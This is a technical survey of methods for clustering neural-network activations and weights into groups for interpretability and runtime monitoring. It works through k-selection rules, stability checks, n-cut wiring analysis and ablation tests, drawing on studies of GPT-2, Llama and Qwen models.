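In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped sentences from gpt-oss-20b's reasoning as it moved through a grid described in text. They averaged the activations at one layer over each sentence, which gave 153,622 vectors. They sampled 25,000 of these, kept the 100 directions with the most variance and scaled the vectors to equal length. HDBSCAN left 77.1% of the sentences ungrouped, so they used k-means with 12 groups, which assigns every sentence to a group.

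Okcu and colleagues then compared the groups with labels for what each sentence was doing, such as reading the grid or working out a move. The overlap was 0.131 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), so they numbered the groups rather than treating them as kinds of reasoning. Group 10 still contained 14.0% of the sentences at which the model settled on a move, compared with 5.9% of sentences at similar positions in the same decisions. That result supports using the groups, but 11 or 13 groups might have worked equally well.

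### How many groups

The number of groups can matter more than the distance measure, as it did for Chen and colleagues' detector on Ministral.

Sometimes the application determines the number of groups. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) compresses language models by grouping similar layers with spectral clustering. To halve a model's size, it sets the number of groups to half the number of layers.

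When nothing else determines the number of groups, a common rule is to keep adding groups until another one barely reduces the within-group sum of squares. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, use this rule for monitors that draw a box around each group. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, write it as a formula that stops at k groups when 1 − S(k+1)/S(k) is below a threshold τ, where S(k) is the sum of squares with k groups.

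For the six points, the sum falls from 77.5 to 4, 2.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 as the number of groups rises from one to six. The relative drops are 95%, 38%, 60%, 50% and 100%. With τ at 50%, the rule stops at two groups. With τ at 30%, it continues until every point has its own group.

The right threshold also depends on the number of coordinates. Splitting one round Gaussian cloud in half reduces the sum by 64% in one dimension but by only 0.6% in 100 dimensions. Separating two genuinely distinct groups of equal size, with means 4 standard deviations apart, reduces the sum by only 4% in 100 dimensions. A 10% threshold would therefore accept the false split in one dimension and reject the real one in 100.

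Wu and colleagues also measure how tightly the groups fill their regions. They draw one box around all the data, divide it into equal cells, and calculate coverage as the share of cells touched by the smaller boxes around the groups. In their example, five points give a grid of 25 cells, and the boxes around two groups touch 4 and 3 cells, so coverage is 7/25, or 0.28. Lower coverage means the monitor accepts less empty space. Using tiny groups can make coverage very low, but Wu and colleagues warn that such groups overfit. They recommend setting τ separately for each class because the best value differed between the classes of their image classifier.

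The silhouette compares a point's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the nearest other group, b. A point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the overall score is the average over all points. For the six points, the overall score is 0.81 with two groups and 0.48 with three. It is undefined for one group, so it cannot be used to decide whether to split the data at all.

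Likelihood penalties can help choose the number of groups. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is p ln n − 2 ln L, where p is the number of fitted parameters, n the number of points and L the likelihood of the data under the model. A lower BIC is better. With 25,000 vectors of 100 entries, an extra Gaussian with a full covariance matrix adds about 52,000 to the penalty, so it has to raise the log-likelihood by about 1 per vector to lower the BIC.

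The gap statistic compares the logarithm of the within-group sum of squares with its average on random points spread evenly over the same region. The number of groups selected this way can be one.

Schubert tested these rules on toy data, along with several elbow detectors, which look for a bend in the plot of the sum of squares against k. The table shows the number of groups each rule selected, with k capped at 100 for the first dataset and 25 for the others. The BIC row uses a corrected version of the formula.

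| Rule | 25 groups, some touching | One Gaussian cloud | Points spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneedle, an elbow detector | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Silhouette | 21 | 3 | 4 |
| BIC | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap statistic | 30 | 1 | 21 |

BIC picked the right number of groups each time, but these datasets suit it. Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, so a mixture may need several Gaussians to describe one oddly shaped group, and BIC will count each Gaussian as a separate group.

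### Choosing the number with labels

Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, chose the number of groups, k, using labels for which responses contained hallucinations, or made-up facts. They reduced the activation vectors to 100 dimensions and ran k-means with different values of k. They scored each group by how far its hallucination rate was from 0% or 100%, whichever was nearer, so a group with a rate of 20% scored 20 and one with a rate of 95% scored 5. They chose the k with the lowest average score.

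This score improves as groups shrink, even when the labels are random. If each label were assigned by coin toss, groups of four would score 31 on average, pairs 25 and single vectors 0. Choosing k on some of the labelled responses and scoring the groups on the rest would reveal this overfitting.

Another problem with the data was that each hallucinated response contributed vectors from only the five layers most associated with its hallucinations, while each other response contributed vectors from all 32. A group made up mostly of vectors from rarely selected layers would therefore have a low hallucination rate regardless of the responses' content. Mao and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in their groups, so these groups are a weak basis for a hallucination monitor.

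### Using several resolutions

In community detection, a resolution setting takes the place of k. One way to choose it is to look for a range over which the groups don't change. *ISBC* (2026) converts text embeddings into short binary codes and groups the entries that tend to be active together. The Leiden algorithm returned the same three groups at resolutions of 0.75 and 1.25, two groups at 0.5, and four at 1.5 and 2. Three is a reasonable choice, but the stable range is narrow.

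No single resolution suits a network that has both small and large groups. One option is to cluster at several resolutions and pool the results. Shilov and colleagues did this in their study of neurons, using six settings from 32 to 1,024. Pooled groups can overlap or contain one another, so each needs its own test before it gets a monitor.

### Checks before trusting a grouping

A simple check is to rerun the method with new random seeds and measure how well the results agree. The Rand index is the share of pairs of points that two groupings either both put together or both keep apart. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects this for chance, so 1 means identical groupings and 0 is the average for random groupings with the same group sizes.

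With k = 2, the six points form the same groups whichever two of them are the starting centroids. With k = 3, there are four equally good groupings. One run might return {1}, {2, 3} and {8, 9, 10}, and another {1, 2, 3}, {8, 9} and {10}. These two groupings agree on 11 of the 15 pairs of points, which gives a Rand index of 0.73 but an ARI of only 0.32.

*Clozing the Gap* (2026) compared five k-means runs on the vectors that GPT-2 stores for its tokens. The agreement between runs, measured by ARI, fell as k increased but stayed far above 0. In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) grouped failed attempts at reasoning problems by three statistics, using k-means with four groups. They took the starting centroids from a rule-based classifier. Because a fixed start gives the same groups on every run with the same data, testing agreement between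 runs also requires random starts.

Other settings also need varying. *Router Prior Bias* (2026) groups parts of language models that are active together, using a graph that keeps only the strongest 10% of links. It repeats the analysis with 5%, 15% and 20% of links, with four seeds, and with Leiden instead of Louvain.

To test whether the groups depend on the sample, an engineer can cluster two separate halves of the data, assign each point in the second half to the nearest centroid from the first, and compute the ARI between these assignments and the groups found by clustering the second half. Rerunning the clustering with new seeds doesn't test this, because the data stay the same. Sentences from one conversation should all go into the same half, because they resemble one another.

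A clustering can be stable even when the number of groups, k, is wrong. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering Stability*, describes data with three groups, two of them close together, where k-means with k = 2 merges the close pair every time. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) addresses this by also testing stability inside each group. If a group splits the same way every time, k is probably too small.

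K-means can produce stable groups from data that contain no real groups. On one round Gaussian cloud in two dimensions with a standard deviation of 1, k-means with k = 2 cuts through the middle and places its centroids about 1.6 apart. The cut can run in any direction, and its direction changes from sample to sample. Two cuts at right angles have an ARI of 0, but the average over all angles is 1/3, so an ARI above 0 is weak evidence of real groups. If the cloud is three times as long as it is wide, the cut crosses the long axis every time. With enough points, the ARI is then close to 1, although the data form a single group.

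The remaining check is to compare the data with a null model. Von Luxburg describes one option, shuffling each coordinate separately across the points. This preserves the range of every coordinate but destroys the correlations between them. A cloud stretched along a diagonal becomes much rounder after shuffling, so the real data would look more stable than the null model even if the real data contain only one group.

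A stricter null model for activation vectors draws random points from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the data. The engineer runs the same clustering method with the same settings on the real and random data, then compares the ARI and silhouette scores. If the real data score no higher, these scores are not evidence for more than one group. For neurons grouped by their connections, the usual null model shuffles the weights instead.

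## Grouping neurons by how they are wired

Neurons can be grouped by their connecting weights without running any inputs, so the groups don't depend on a choice of test data. This is useful for a monitor, since harmful inputs may look nothing like the test data. The method assumes that strongly connected neurons perform a function together.

### From weights to a graph

Filan and colleagues treat every neuron, including the network's inputs and outputs, as a node in a graph. The edge between two neurons in adjacent layers has a strength equal to the absolute value of the weight between them, so weights of -4 and 4 give equally strong edges.

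In a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters across an image, the nodes are channels, each of which is the output of one filter at every position. The weights from one channel to another form a small grid called a kernel slice. The edge strength is the slice's L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. A 3 × 3 slice filled with 0.1s and -0.1s gives an edge strength of 0.9.

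Suppose neurons A and C are in one layer and B and D are in the next. The weights are 4 from A to B, -4 from C to D, 1 from C to B, and 0 from A to D. The graph has three edges: A-B and C-D with strength 4, and C-B with strength 1.

The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how cleanly a grouping divides the graph:

n-cut = Σ W(X, rest) / vol(X)

The sum runs over the groups. W(X, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave group X, and vol(X) adds up the strengths of the edges at each neuron in X, so it counts edges inside the group twice. For {A, B}, the volume is 4 + 5 = 9, and one edge of strength 1 leaves the group. The same is true of {C, D}, so the n-cut is 1/9 + 1/9 = 0.22. Splitting {A, C} from {B, D} cuts every edge and gives 9/9 + 9/9 = 2, the worst possible score for two groups. This split puts each layer in its own group, which always scores badly because neurons in the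 same layer have no edges between them.

Dividing by volume stops the measure from favouring splits that detach a single weakly connected neuron. If a fifth neuron, E, is connected only to D, by an edge of strength 0.5, detaching E cuts less edge strength than separating {A, B} from the rest. But detaching E has an n-cut of 1.03, compared with 0.21 for separating {A, B}, because all of E's edge strength crosses the boundary.

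The n-cut divided by the number of groups is roughly the share of a typical group's edge strength that leaves the group. In the four-neuron example it is 11%. Finding the grouping with the lowest n-cut takes too long on a real network, so Filan and colleagues approximate that grouping with spectral clustering.

Rescaling a neuron's weights can change the graph without changing the network's behaviour. If B is a ReLU neuron, multiplying its bias and incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output the same. But the edges A-B and B-C become 40 and 10, and the best n-cut of the four-neuron graph rises from 0.22 to 0.67, so it makes sense to put all neurons on a common scale first, as Filan and colleagues did when they trained networks to have cleaner groups.

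Modularity, the score that the Louvain algorithm maximises, is an alternative to the n-cut. Its usual null model allows an edge between any two nodes, which doesn't fit a layered network. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) used Louvain as a baseline on networks trained by reinforcement learning and found that it has limitations there because neural networks differ from the networks it usually handles.

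### Comparing a network with its shuffles

A low n-cut can result from the sizes of the weights rather than their arrangement. To check for this, Filan and colleagues shuffle the entries of each weight matrix, group the shuffled network the same way and compare the n-cuts. In a third of all shuffles of the four-neuron example, the two large weights share no neuron and the n-cut is also 0.22, so the original score is not evidence of learned structure.

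An earlier paper from the same group, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), applied this test to multilayer perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Training ended with pruning, which set 90% of the weights to zero. The test divided each network's neurons into four groups and compared the network with 320 shuffled versions of itself. Of the 10 networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 7 scored better than all their shuffled versions. So did all 10 trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), but only 1 of 10 trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10). Five of the CIFAR-10 networks scored worse than all of theirs. With dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, the number of networks that scored better than all their shuffled versions rose to 10, 10 and 9, respectively.

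The 2021 paper extended the test to convolutional networks, using 12 groups and 50 shuffles. The table shows how many of five trained networks scored better than all their shuffled versions. L2 is a training penalty on the squares of the weights, and VGG is a deeper convolutional design.

| Network and data | Training | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | Plain | 5 | 5 |
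| Perceptron, MNIST | Dropout | 5 | 5 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | L2 | 1 | 3 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | L2 | 5 | 0 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Plain | 0 | 0 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 0 | 5 |

The results vary too much for an engineer to assume that a new network will pass. They also depend on the number of groups. When Filan and colleagues divided the neurons into two groups instead of 12, none of 40 pruned perceptrons scored better than its shuffled versions.

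Even the networks that passed had weak boundaries between groups. In the pruned MNIST perceptrons, about 74% of a typical group's edge strength went to neurons outside the group, compared with 77% in their shuffles. Dropout lowered the figure to 70%. The 2020 paper called its networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Filan and colleagues also tested six published image classifiers trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, and each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles. But ResNet-50's n-cut was only 1.4% below its shuffles' average.

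Pruning reduced the n-cut of the perceptrons and of their shuffles. It also widened the gap between them, from 1% to 3% with plain training and from 3% to 10% with dropout. The effect of dropout is surprising, because one might expect a network that can't rely on any one neuron to spread its connections more widely.

The groups appear to form as a network learns. Perceptrons that failed to learn random labels for 60,000 random images never divided into groups more cleanly than copies with shuffled weights, while all 10 that memorised a smaller random set without dropout did. But random labels contain no meaningful subtasks, so a cleaner division doesn't mean that each group has a function a person could name.

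### What the groups do

Hod, Filan and colleagues tested whether groups of neurons formed by wiring have distinct functions (*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, 2021). They divided each group by layer and compared each piece with 19 random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer.

They measured a piece's importance by how much accuracy the network lost when they ablated it, and checked whether accuracy fell more for some classes than others. They also generated an image that activated the piece's neurons as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly activate the whole piece, the neurons in that piece probably respond to related features.

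The table gives the average effect for groups found from the weights of the whole network. A score of 1 means no difference from random sets, 1.2 means a value one and a half times that of random sets, and 0.68 means about half.

| Network | Accuracy lost | Uneven damage across classes | Shared visual features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 1.123 | 0.701 | 1.003 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 0.837 | 0.527 | 0.998 |
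| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.682 | 0.407 | 0.871 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.205 | 0.790 | 1.043 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.926 | 0.957 | not tested |

In three of the five networks, ablating a typical wiring group did less damage than ablating random neurons. But in every network, more groups than expected ranked near the top of their random sets for importance. Although a few wiring groups matter a great deal, giving every group its own monitor would waste effort on the many that hardly matter.

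The damage was also spread more evenly across classes than for random sets, so an alarm from a wiring group doesn't indicate a problem with a particular class, such as the digit 7. The evidence that neurons in a group share visual features is better but still mixed. Hod and colleagues report reliable coherence overall, but the groups from whole-network weights showed a clear average advantage only in the ImageNet models. Groups based on correlated activity scored about the same on most tests, but much higher on the visual-feature test for CIFAR-10, at 1.327.

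### Training for cleaner groups

Changing the training may strengthen boundaries that are weak after ordinary training. Filan and colleagues added a penalty on the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of the normalised graph Laplacian, which are small when the graph divides easily. They tested it on small perceptrons trained on shrunken MNIST images. In pruned networks, the penalty reduced the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51 and raised the number of networks with a lower n-cut than all their shuffled versions from 4 of 10 to 7 of 10. Test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%, so the error rate rose by more than half, though Filan and colleagues describe the loss as small. Without pruning, accuracy held up, but only 1 of 10 networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled versions.

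A method that takes less computation changes only the starting weights. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of 10 random tags, then multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. These factors keep the average absolute weight about the same. In pruned MNIST perceptrons, the share of edge strength leaving a typical group fell from 74% to 48%, while test accuracy went from 98.4% to 98.3%. A milder version had little effect on convolutional networks.

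Other methods act on the connections during training. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) assigns each neuron a position in space and penalises each connection by its length times its absolute weight. It also swaps neurons to shorten the connections. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) derives a penalty from noise whose size scales as a neuron's output raised to a power α. The connections became more modular as α rose from 0 to 2.

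Training a network to have fewer connections between groups of neurons doesn't guarantee that the groups will be more specialised. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that the groups in ordinary trained networks were highly entangled, so they trained image classifiers with a loss that discourages connections between groups. They first reported that the resulting networks learned separate, smaller circuits (the parts of a network needed for a task). In a later abstract, Golechha and colleagues still report smaller circuits but no increase in task specialisation, which removes much of the reason to train for more separate groups when the goal is monitoring.

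### Wiring groups in transformers

Little work since 2025 has grouped transformer components by their wiring, and most of it concerns attention heads. One difficulty is that no weights directly connect neurons in different layers. Each neuron or head instead reads from a shared activation vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output to that vector. The strength of the connection between two components therefore has to be calculated from how well the output directions of one match the input directions of the other.

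Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calculates this match as

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where W is the matrix with which the earlier component writes to the stream, R is the matrix with which the later one reads from it, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For two neurons, C is the absolute cosine between the first neuron's output weights and the second's input weights. If the directions were random, C² would average 1/d for a stream with d entries. GPT-2 small has 768 entries, so a typical chance value of C is about 0.04.

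Wang scored every possible connection between the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small and kept those that stood out from other connections of the same type that spanned the same number of layers. The Louvain algorithm divided the resulting graph into five groups. Nine reruns with other random seeds gave similar groups, with an average ARI of 0.84. One group of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads.

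To test this group, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, and measured how much better it predicted the copy. Freezing all 30 heads at their average output removed 94.7% of that improvement. Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, and freezing only the other 25 removed 72.9%. These two losses add up to more than 94.7%, so part of the copying depends on both sets of heads. A monitor that watched only the five induction heads would miss much of what the model uses to copy. This result is the best evidence here for monitoring a whole wiring group.

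Wang repeated the ablation on five other models. Each control figure in the table is the median for five random sets of heads.

| Model | Heads in the group | Copying lost | Random heads, same layers | Random heads outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
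| Pythia 160M | 25 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 443 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The result is convincing for the two smaller GPT-2 models. In GPT-Neo, random heads do nearly as much damage. The group in Pythia 2.8B contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so half of the heads in a typical same-layer control also belong to the group. Monitoring a group that size is not much different from monitoring the whole model. Wang also chose the group because its function was already known, and did not test what the other four groups in GPT-2 small do.

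There is less evidence for neurons. GPT-2 small has 140,927 pairs of neurons with a C of at least 0.2, where chance would produce about 14, so chance doesn't explain the wiring between neurons. Wang didn't divide the neurons into groups, but ablated those most strongly connected to the induction heads. The top 100 accounted for less than 1% of copying. The top 1,000 accounted for 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes a different language-model design, in which a neuron graph with positive modularity appears during training, but positive modularity doesn't show what the groups do.

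### Whether to monitor a wiring group

A wiring group is a reasonable candidate for monitoring, but its wiring alone doesn't justify a monitor. The network should first divide into groups more cleanly than copies of it with shuffled weights. Each group should then pass an ablation test such as the one in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, which counted the part of a group within a layer as important only if it met three conditions. It had to contain at least 5% of the layer's neurons, ablating it had to reduce accuracy by more than one percentage point, and that reduction had to be larger than for any of 100 random sets of the same size from that layer. Someone building a monitor might relax the size condition, since a small group can still matter for safety.

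Some networks may have no suitable groups of neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on 11 cognitive tasks. For two unrelated tasks, they looked for two sets of neurons such that ablating each set would harm only one task. In networks using the tanh function, which levels off at -1 and 1, sets chosen by each neuron's role in the tasks scored 0.00 for this separation, and a search for better sets reached only 0.08. Ablating combinations of neurons, found by rotating the axes of the activation space, raised the score to 0.37. In networks using softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, sets of neurons scored 0.59 without this rotation.

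Saha and colleagues' search allowed any division of the neurons, so groups based on wiring would probably fail in the tanh networks too, though the study didn't group neurons that way. A monitor for such a network should track directions in activation space instead of groups of neurons.

The weak boundaries also make faults harder to locate. When 70% of a group's edge strength leads outside it, a fault in one group can easily disturb the others, so the group that raises the alarm may not be where the fault began. None of these studies built a monitor from wiring groups, and no one has yet measured the gain over a single rule for the whole network.

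## Grouping neurons by how they act together

A network's weights show which neurons could affect each other. Recording the network as it processes text shows which neurons matter at the same time, and for what kind of text. But neurons that matter only for rare or harmful prompts may never form a group, because the recordings contain too few of those prompts.

Shilov and colleagues applied this approach to Llama-3.1-8B and found the six-neuron group for words after "an". Half of their ten million prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical text. They added about 500,000 prompts from smaller sources, such as computer code and quiz questions.

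### Scoring each neuron's influence

For each prompt, they took the token to which the model gave the highest probability, then scored every MLP neuron at the prompt's last position:

score = |h × ∂log p/∂h|

Here h is the neuron's output, p is the probability of the predicted token, and ∂log p/∂h is the rate at which log p changes with h. The product estimates how much log p would change if h fell to zero. If a neuron's output is 2 and each extra unit raises log p by 0.3, the score is 0.6. Switching the neuron off would cut p to about 55% of its original value, provided log p changes at a constant rate as h falls to zero. Because the score is an absolute value, a neuron that lowers p can score as high as one that raises it.

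As a check, Shilov and colleagues looked for neurons that Feucht and colleagues had linked to arithmetic in one layer of the same model. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 linked to plain addition and 14 of the 15 linked to questions about weekdays.

For each prompt, they kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 of 430,080 neurons. They left out the last two layers because influence there was spread over more neurons. A group can have more than five neurons in a layer because different prompts select different neurons. For example, one multiplication group has 42 neurons across four layers, although a single prompt can select only 20 in those layers.

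### Correcting for popularity

Two frequently selected neurons will often appear together even if they are unrelated. Shilov and colleagues therefore gave each pair a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which its count of joint appearances exceeds the count expected by chance. They don't give a formula, but the usual one holds fixed the number of prompts on which each neuron appears and assumes those prompts are chosen at random. If neuron A appears on a of N prompts and neuron B on b of them, the expected count is ab/N, and the standard deviation is √(ab(N − a)(N − b) / (N²(N − 1))).

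The table applies this to four invented pairs in 10,000 prompts.

| Pair | A appears | B appears | Expected together | Standard deviation | Actually together | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 6.5 | 110 | 9.2 |
| Popular | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 25 | 2,560 | 2.4 |
| Rare | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 9.9 |
| Same topic | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 9 | 400 | 33 |

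The popular pair coincides far more often than the ordinary pair but has a much lower z-score. Shilov and colleagues linked two neurons only if their z-score was at least 8. A threshold this high makes sense because 430,080 neurons form about 92 billion pairs. If the z-scores followed a bell curve, a threshold of 3 would link more than 100 million pairs by chance alone.

The rare pair shows why they also required at least five joint appearances. Its z-score of 9.9 comes from a single coincidence.

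The last pair is harder to deal with. Suppose a quarter of the prompts are mathematical, and each neuron is active on 40% of those and no others. The neurons are independent within the mathematical prompts, so both are active on 16% of them, or 400 prompts. The z-score is 33 even though the neurons share only a topic. Shuffling within each topic instead of across the whole dataset would remove this effect. A high z-score is a reason to test two neurons jointly, but it can't show that they work together.

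With this formula, the z-score equals √(N − 1) times the correlation between the two neurons' appearances. For ten million prompts, √(N − 1) is about 3,162, so a z-score of 8 requires a correlation of only 0.0025. Most of the selection must therefore happen during clustering.

### From links to groups

Shilov and colleagues used the Leiden algorithm with the Constant Potts Model as its score instead of modularity. This score adds up the link weights inside each group and subtracts γ for every pair of members. The penalty doesn't depend on the rest of the graph, so the score avoids modularity's resolution limit. At γ = 256, the 15 pairs in a group of six must have an average z-score above 256, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08, for the group to score above zero.

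They ran the algorithm at six values of γ. After each run they removed 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the top five in their layer on more than 20% of prompts, and dropped any group with more than 128 members.

Using several resolutions nearly doubled the share of test prompts that the groups explained. Groups from the best single resolution, 256, explained 5.7% of the prompts that Shilov and colleagues had set aside for testing, while groups from all six resolutions explained 10.3%. Adding eight more resolutions raised this only to 10.4%.

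### Testing a group by removing it and by keeping it

Shilov and colleagues tested whether a group explains a prediction by comparing the model's next-token probabilities before and after an ablation. They measured the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), where p is the original probability of each token and q is its probability after the ablation. The divergence is 0 when nothing changes. If the model originally gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.12 when the ablation changes them to 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.79 when it changes them to 0.3 and 0.7.

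A group had to pass three tests on the same prompt and in the same set of layers.

| Test | Neurons ablated in those layers | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity, D(p‖p without the group) | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency, D(p‖p with only the group) | All MLP neurons except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity, D(p‖p without the layers) | All MLP neurons except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

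The last test guards against cases where the MLPs in the chosen layers have no effect on a prediction, since any group of neurons would then pass the sufficiency test.

The "an" group does well on these tests. Shilov and colleagues ablated the six neurons on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an". The median KL divergence was 4.99, while ablating six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. When they instead kept the six, along with four always-on neurons, and ablated all the other MLP neurons in those layers, the median was 0.053. The group is also specific to "an", since 99.7% of the prompts on which it passed all three tests ended in that word.

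Removing the six neurons barely changed the model's predictions for a few prompts. These included common expressions such as "to give you an", which the model still completes with "example".

### Members that can replace each other

The six neurons are partly interchangeable. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of them on 100 prompts where the group passed. They ablated all other neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones. The mean divergence was 0.06 with all six members present and 4.56 with none. With only the layer-14 neuron present, it was 0.68. Removing any single member from the full group, including the layer-14 neuron, left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing the layer-14 and layer-5 neurons together raised it to 0.65, and removing a third member raised it to 2.20.

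An engineer who tested these neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever one of them stopped activating would flag changes that don't affect the output. It makes more sense to monitor this group's combined contribution.

That rule would be wrong for another group, made up of seven neurons that copy a name from earlier in the prompt. Removing one of them, in layer 23, raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A combined score might not reveal the loss of that neuron, because the other six would still look normal. The same method found both groups, but they need different alarm rules, which is a good argument for treating them separately.

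### What the groups leave unwatched

The 10.3% coverage figure is generous because it includes any prompt for which a group explains the MLP contribution of at least one layer. Coverage fell to 8.7% when Shilov and colleagues required a single group to explain at least four layers, and to 3.3% when they required at least twelve.

Some of the successes may also be luck, because each group had many chances to pass with different sets of layers. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues swapped neurons between groups within each layer, creating false groups with the same sizes and layers as the real ones. In a run with one million prompts, the false groups covered 2.91% of prompts and the real ones covered 9.94%. The real groups did clearly better, but passing on one prompt is weak evidence that a group has the right members. A single strong neuron, like the one in layer 14, might be enough for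 a false group to pass the tests.

The covered prompts mostly involve simple behaviours. Shilov and colleagues had a language model label 5,281 of the groups. It put 42.3% of them under common phrases and 19.5% under lowering the probability of a particular word. Grammar accounted for 2.9% of the groups but 15.3% of the prompts that the labelled groups explained. Retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic and recalling facts, accounted for 2.9% of those prompts, or less than 0.2% of all prompts tested. None of the eight labels describes harmful behaviour, though educational pages and Wikipedia would contain few examples of it.

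The method also leaves out attention heads, the last two layers and anything that neurons do before the final token. In a sum such as "2+5=", it misses neurons that respond to the 2 and the 5 at those tokens' positions. Shilov and colleagues point out that failing to find a group doesn't show that none exists, since the data may have had too few relevant prompts.

These groups therefore can't serve as a general safety monitor, but they could add specific checks to one, such as testing whether the copying group still works after someone has altered the weights. Running the ablations on every user's prompt would take a lot of compute, so a live monitor would need a way to detect active groups that takes less. The study doesn't provide one, because the ablation tests are its only way of identifying active groups.

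### Grouping neurons and inputs together

A group of neurons is easier to monitor if the engineer knows which inputs should activate it. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds the groups and their inputs together. It starts with a table that has a row for each neuron and a column for each prompt. Each entry is the average size of the neuron's output over the prompt's tokens, rescaled so that every neuron has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The method then divides the neurons and the prompts into K groups each, and pairs each neuron group with a prompt group to form a block in the table.

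The best division is the one with the highest value of ξ × B. The first factor, ξ, is the average of all entries that lie inside a block. The second is

B = K / Σ 1/(number of neurons × number of prompts)

where the sum runs over the blocks. This is the harmonic mean of the block sizes, and it falls sharply if any block is tiny. Without it, the highest score could come from one huge block and several very small ones.

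Suppose there are four neurons and four prompts. Neurons 1 and 2 have entries of 1 on prompts 1 and 2 and -1 on prompts 3 and 4, and neurons 3 and 4 have the opposite signs. The natural division pairs neurons 1 and 2 with prompts 1 and 2, and neurons 3 and 4 with prompts 3 and 4. This gives two blocks of four entries, all equal to 1, so ξ is 1, B is 4 and the objective is 4. Pairing neuron 1 with prompt 1, and the other three neurons with the other three prompts, gives blocks of one and nine entries. In that case ξ is 0.2, B is 1.8 and the objective is 0.36.

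Checking every possible division would take far too long, so Yu and colleagues use an algorithm called IterD, which starts from a simple clustering such as k-means. It moves each neuron in turn to the group that gives the highest objective value, then does the same for each prompt, and repeats both steps until no neuron or prompt changes group.

They tested it on three Qwen2.5 models with 8,400 prompts from seven categories, including coding, mathematics, translation and writing. They used 7,000 prompts to find the groups and kept 1,400 for testing. To see whether the groups carried useful information, they reduced each prompt to K numbers, the average activation of each neuron group, and trained a simple classifier to predict the category from them. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. The table shows the results for the 7B model. Spectral co-clustering is a version of spectral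 clustering that groups neurons and prompts together.

| Method | Objective in millions, 10 groups | Accuracy, 5 groups | Accuracy, 10 groups | Accuracy, 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 13.1 | 51.2% | 70.7% | 79.3% |
| Spectral clustering | 1.3 | 35.4% | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 16.9 | 49.1% | 64.9% | 77.8% |
| IterD | 25.2 | 60.0% | 75.4% | 81.8% |

The first column of results is weak evidence about which groups are better, because it shows the objective that IterD maximises and the other methods don't.

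Accuracy is a fairer comparison, and IterD had the highest in all 24 combinations of model, classifier and number of groups. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from 0.2 to 7.5 percentage points. With 20 groups on the 7B model, it led k-means by only 2.5 points. Yu and colleagues didn't try random groups of neurons, so it's unclear how much of the 81.8% depends on good grouping. They also kept only prompts that fit exactly one category, which makes separate blocks easier to find than in ordinary use.

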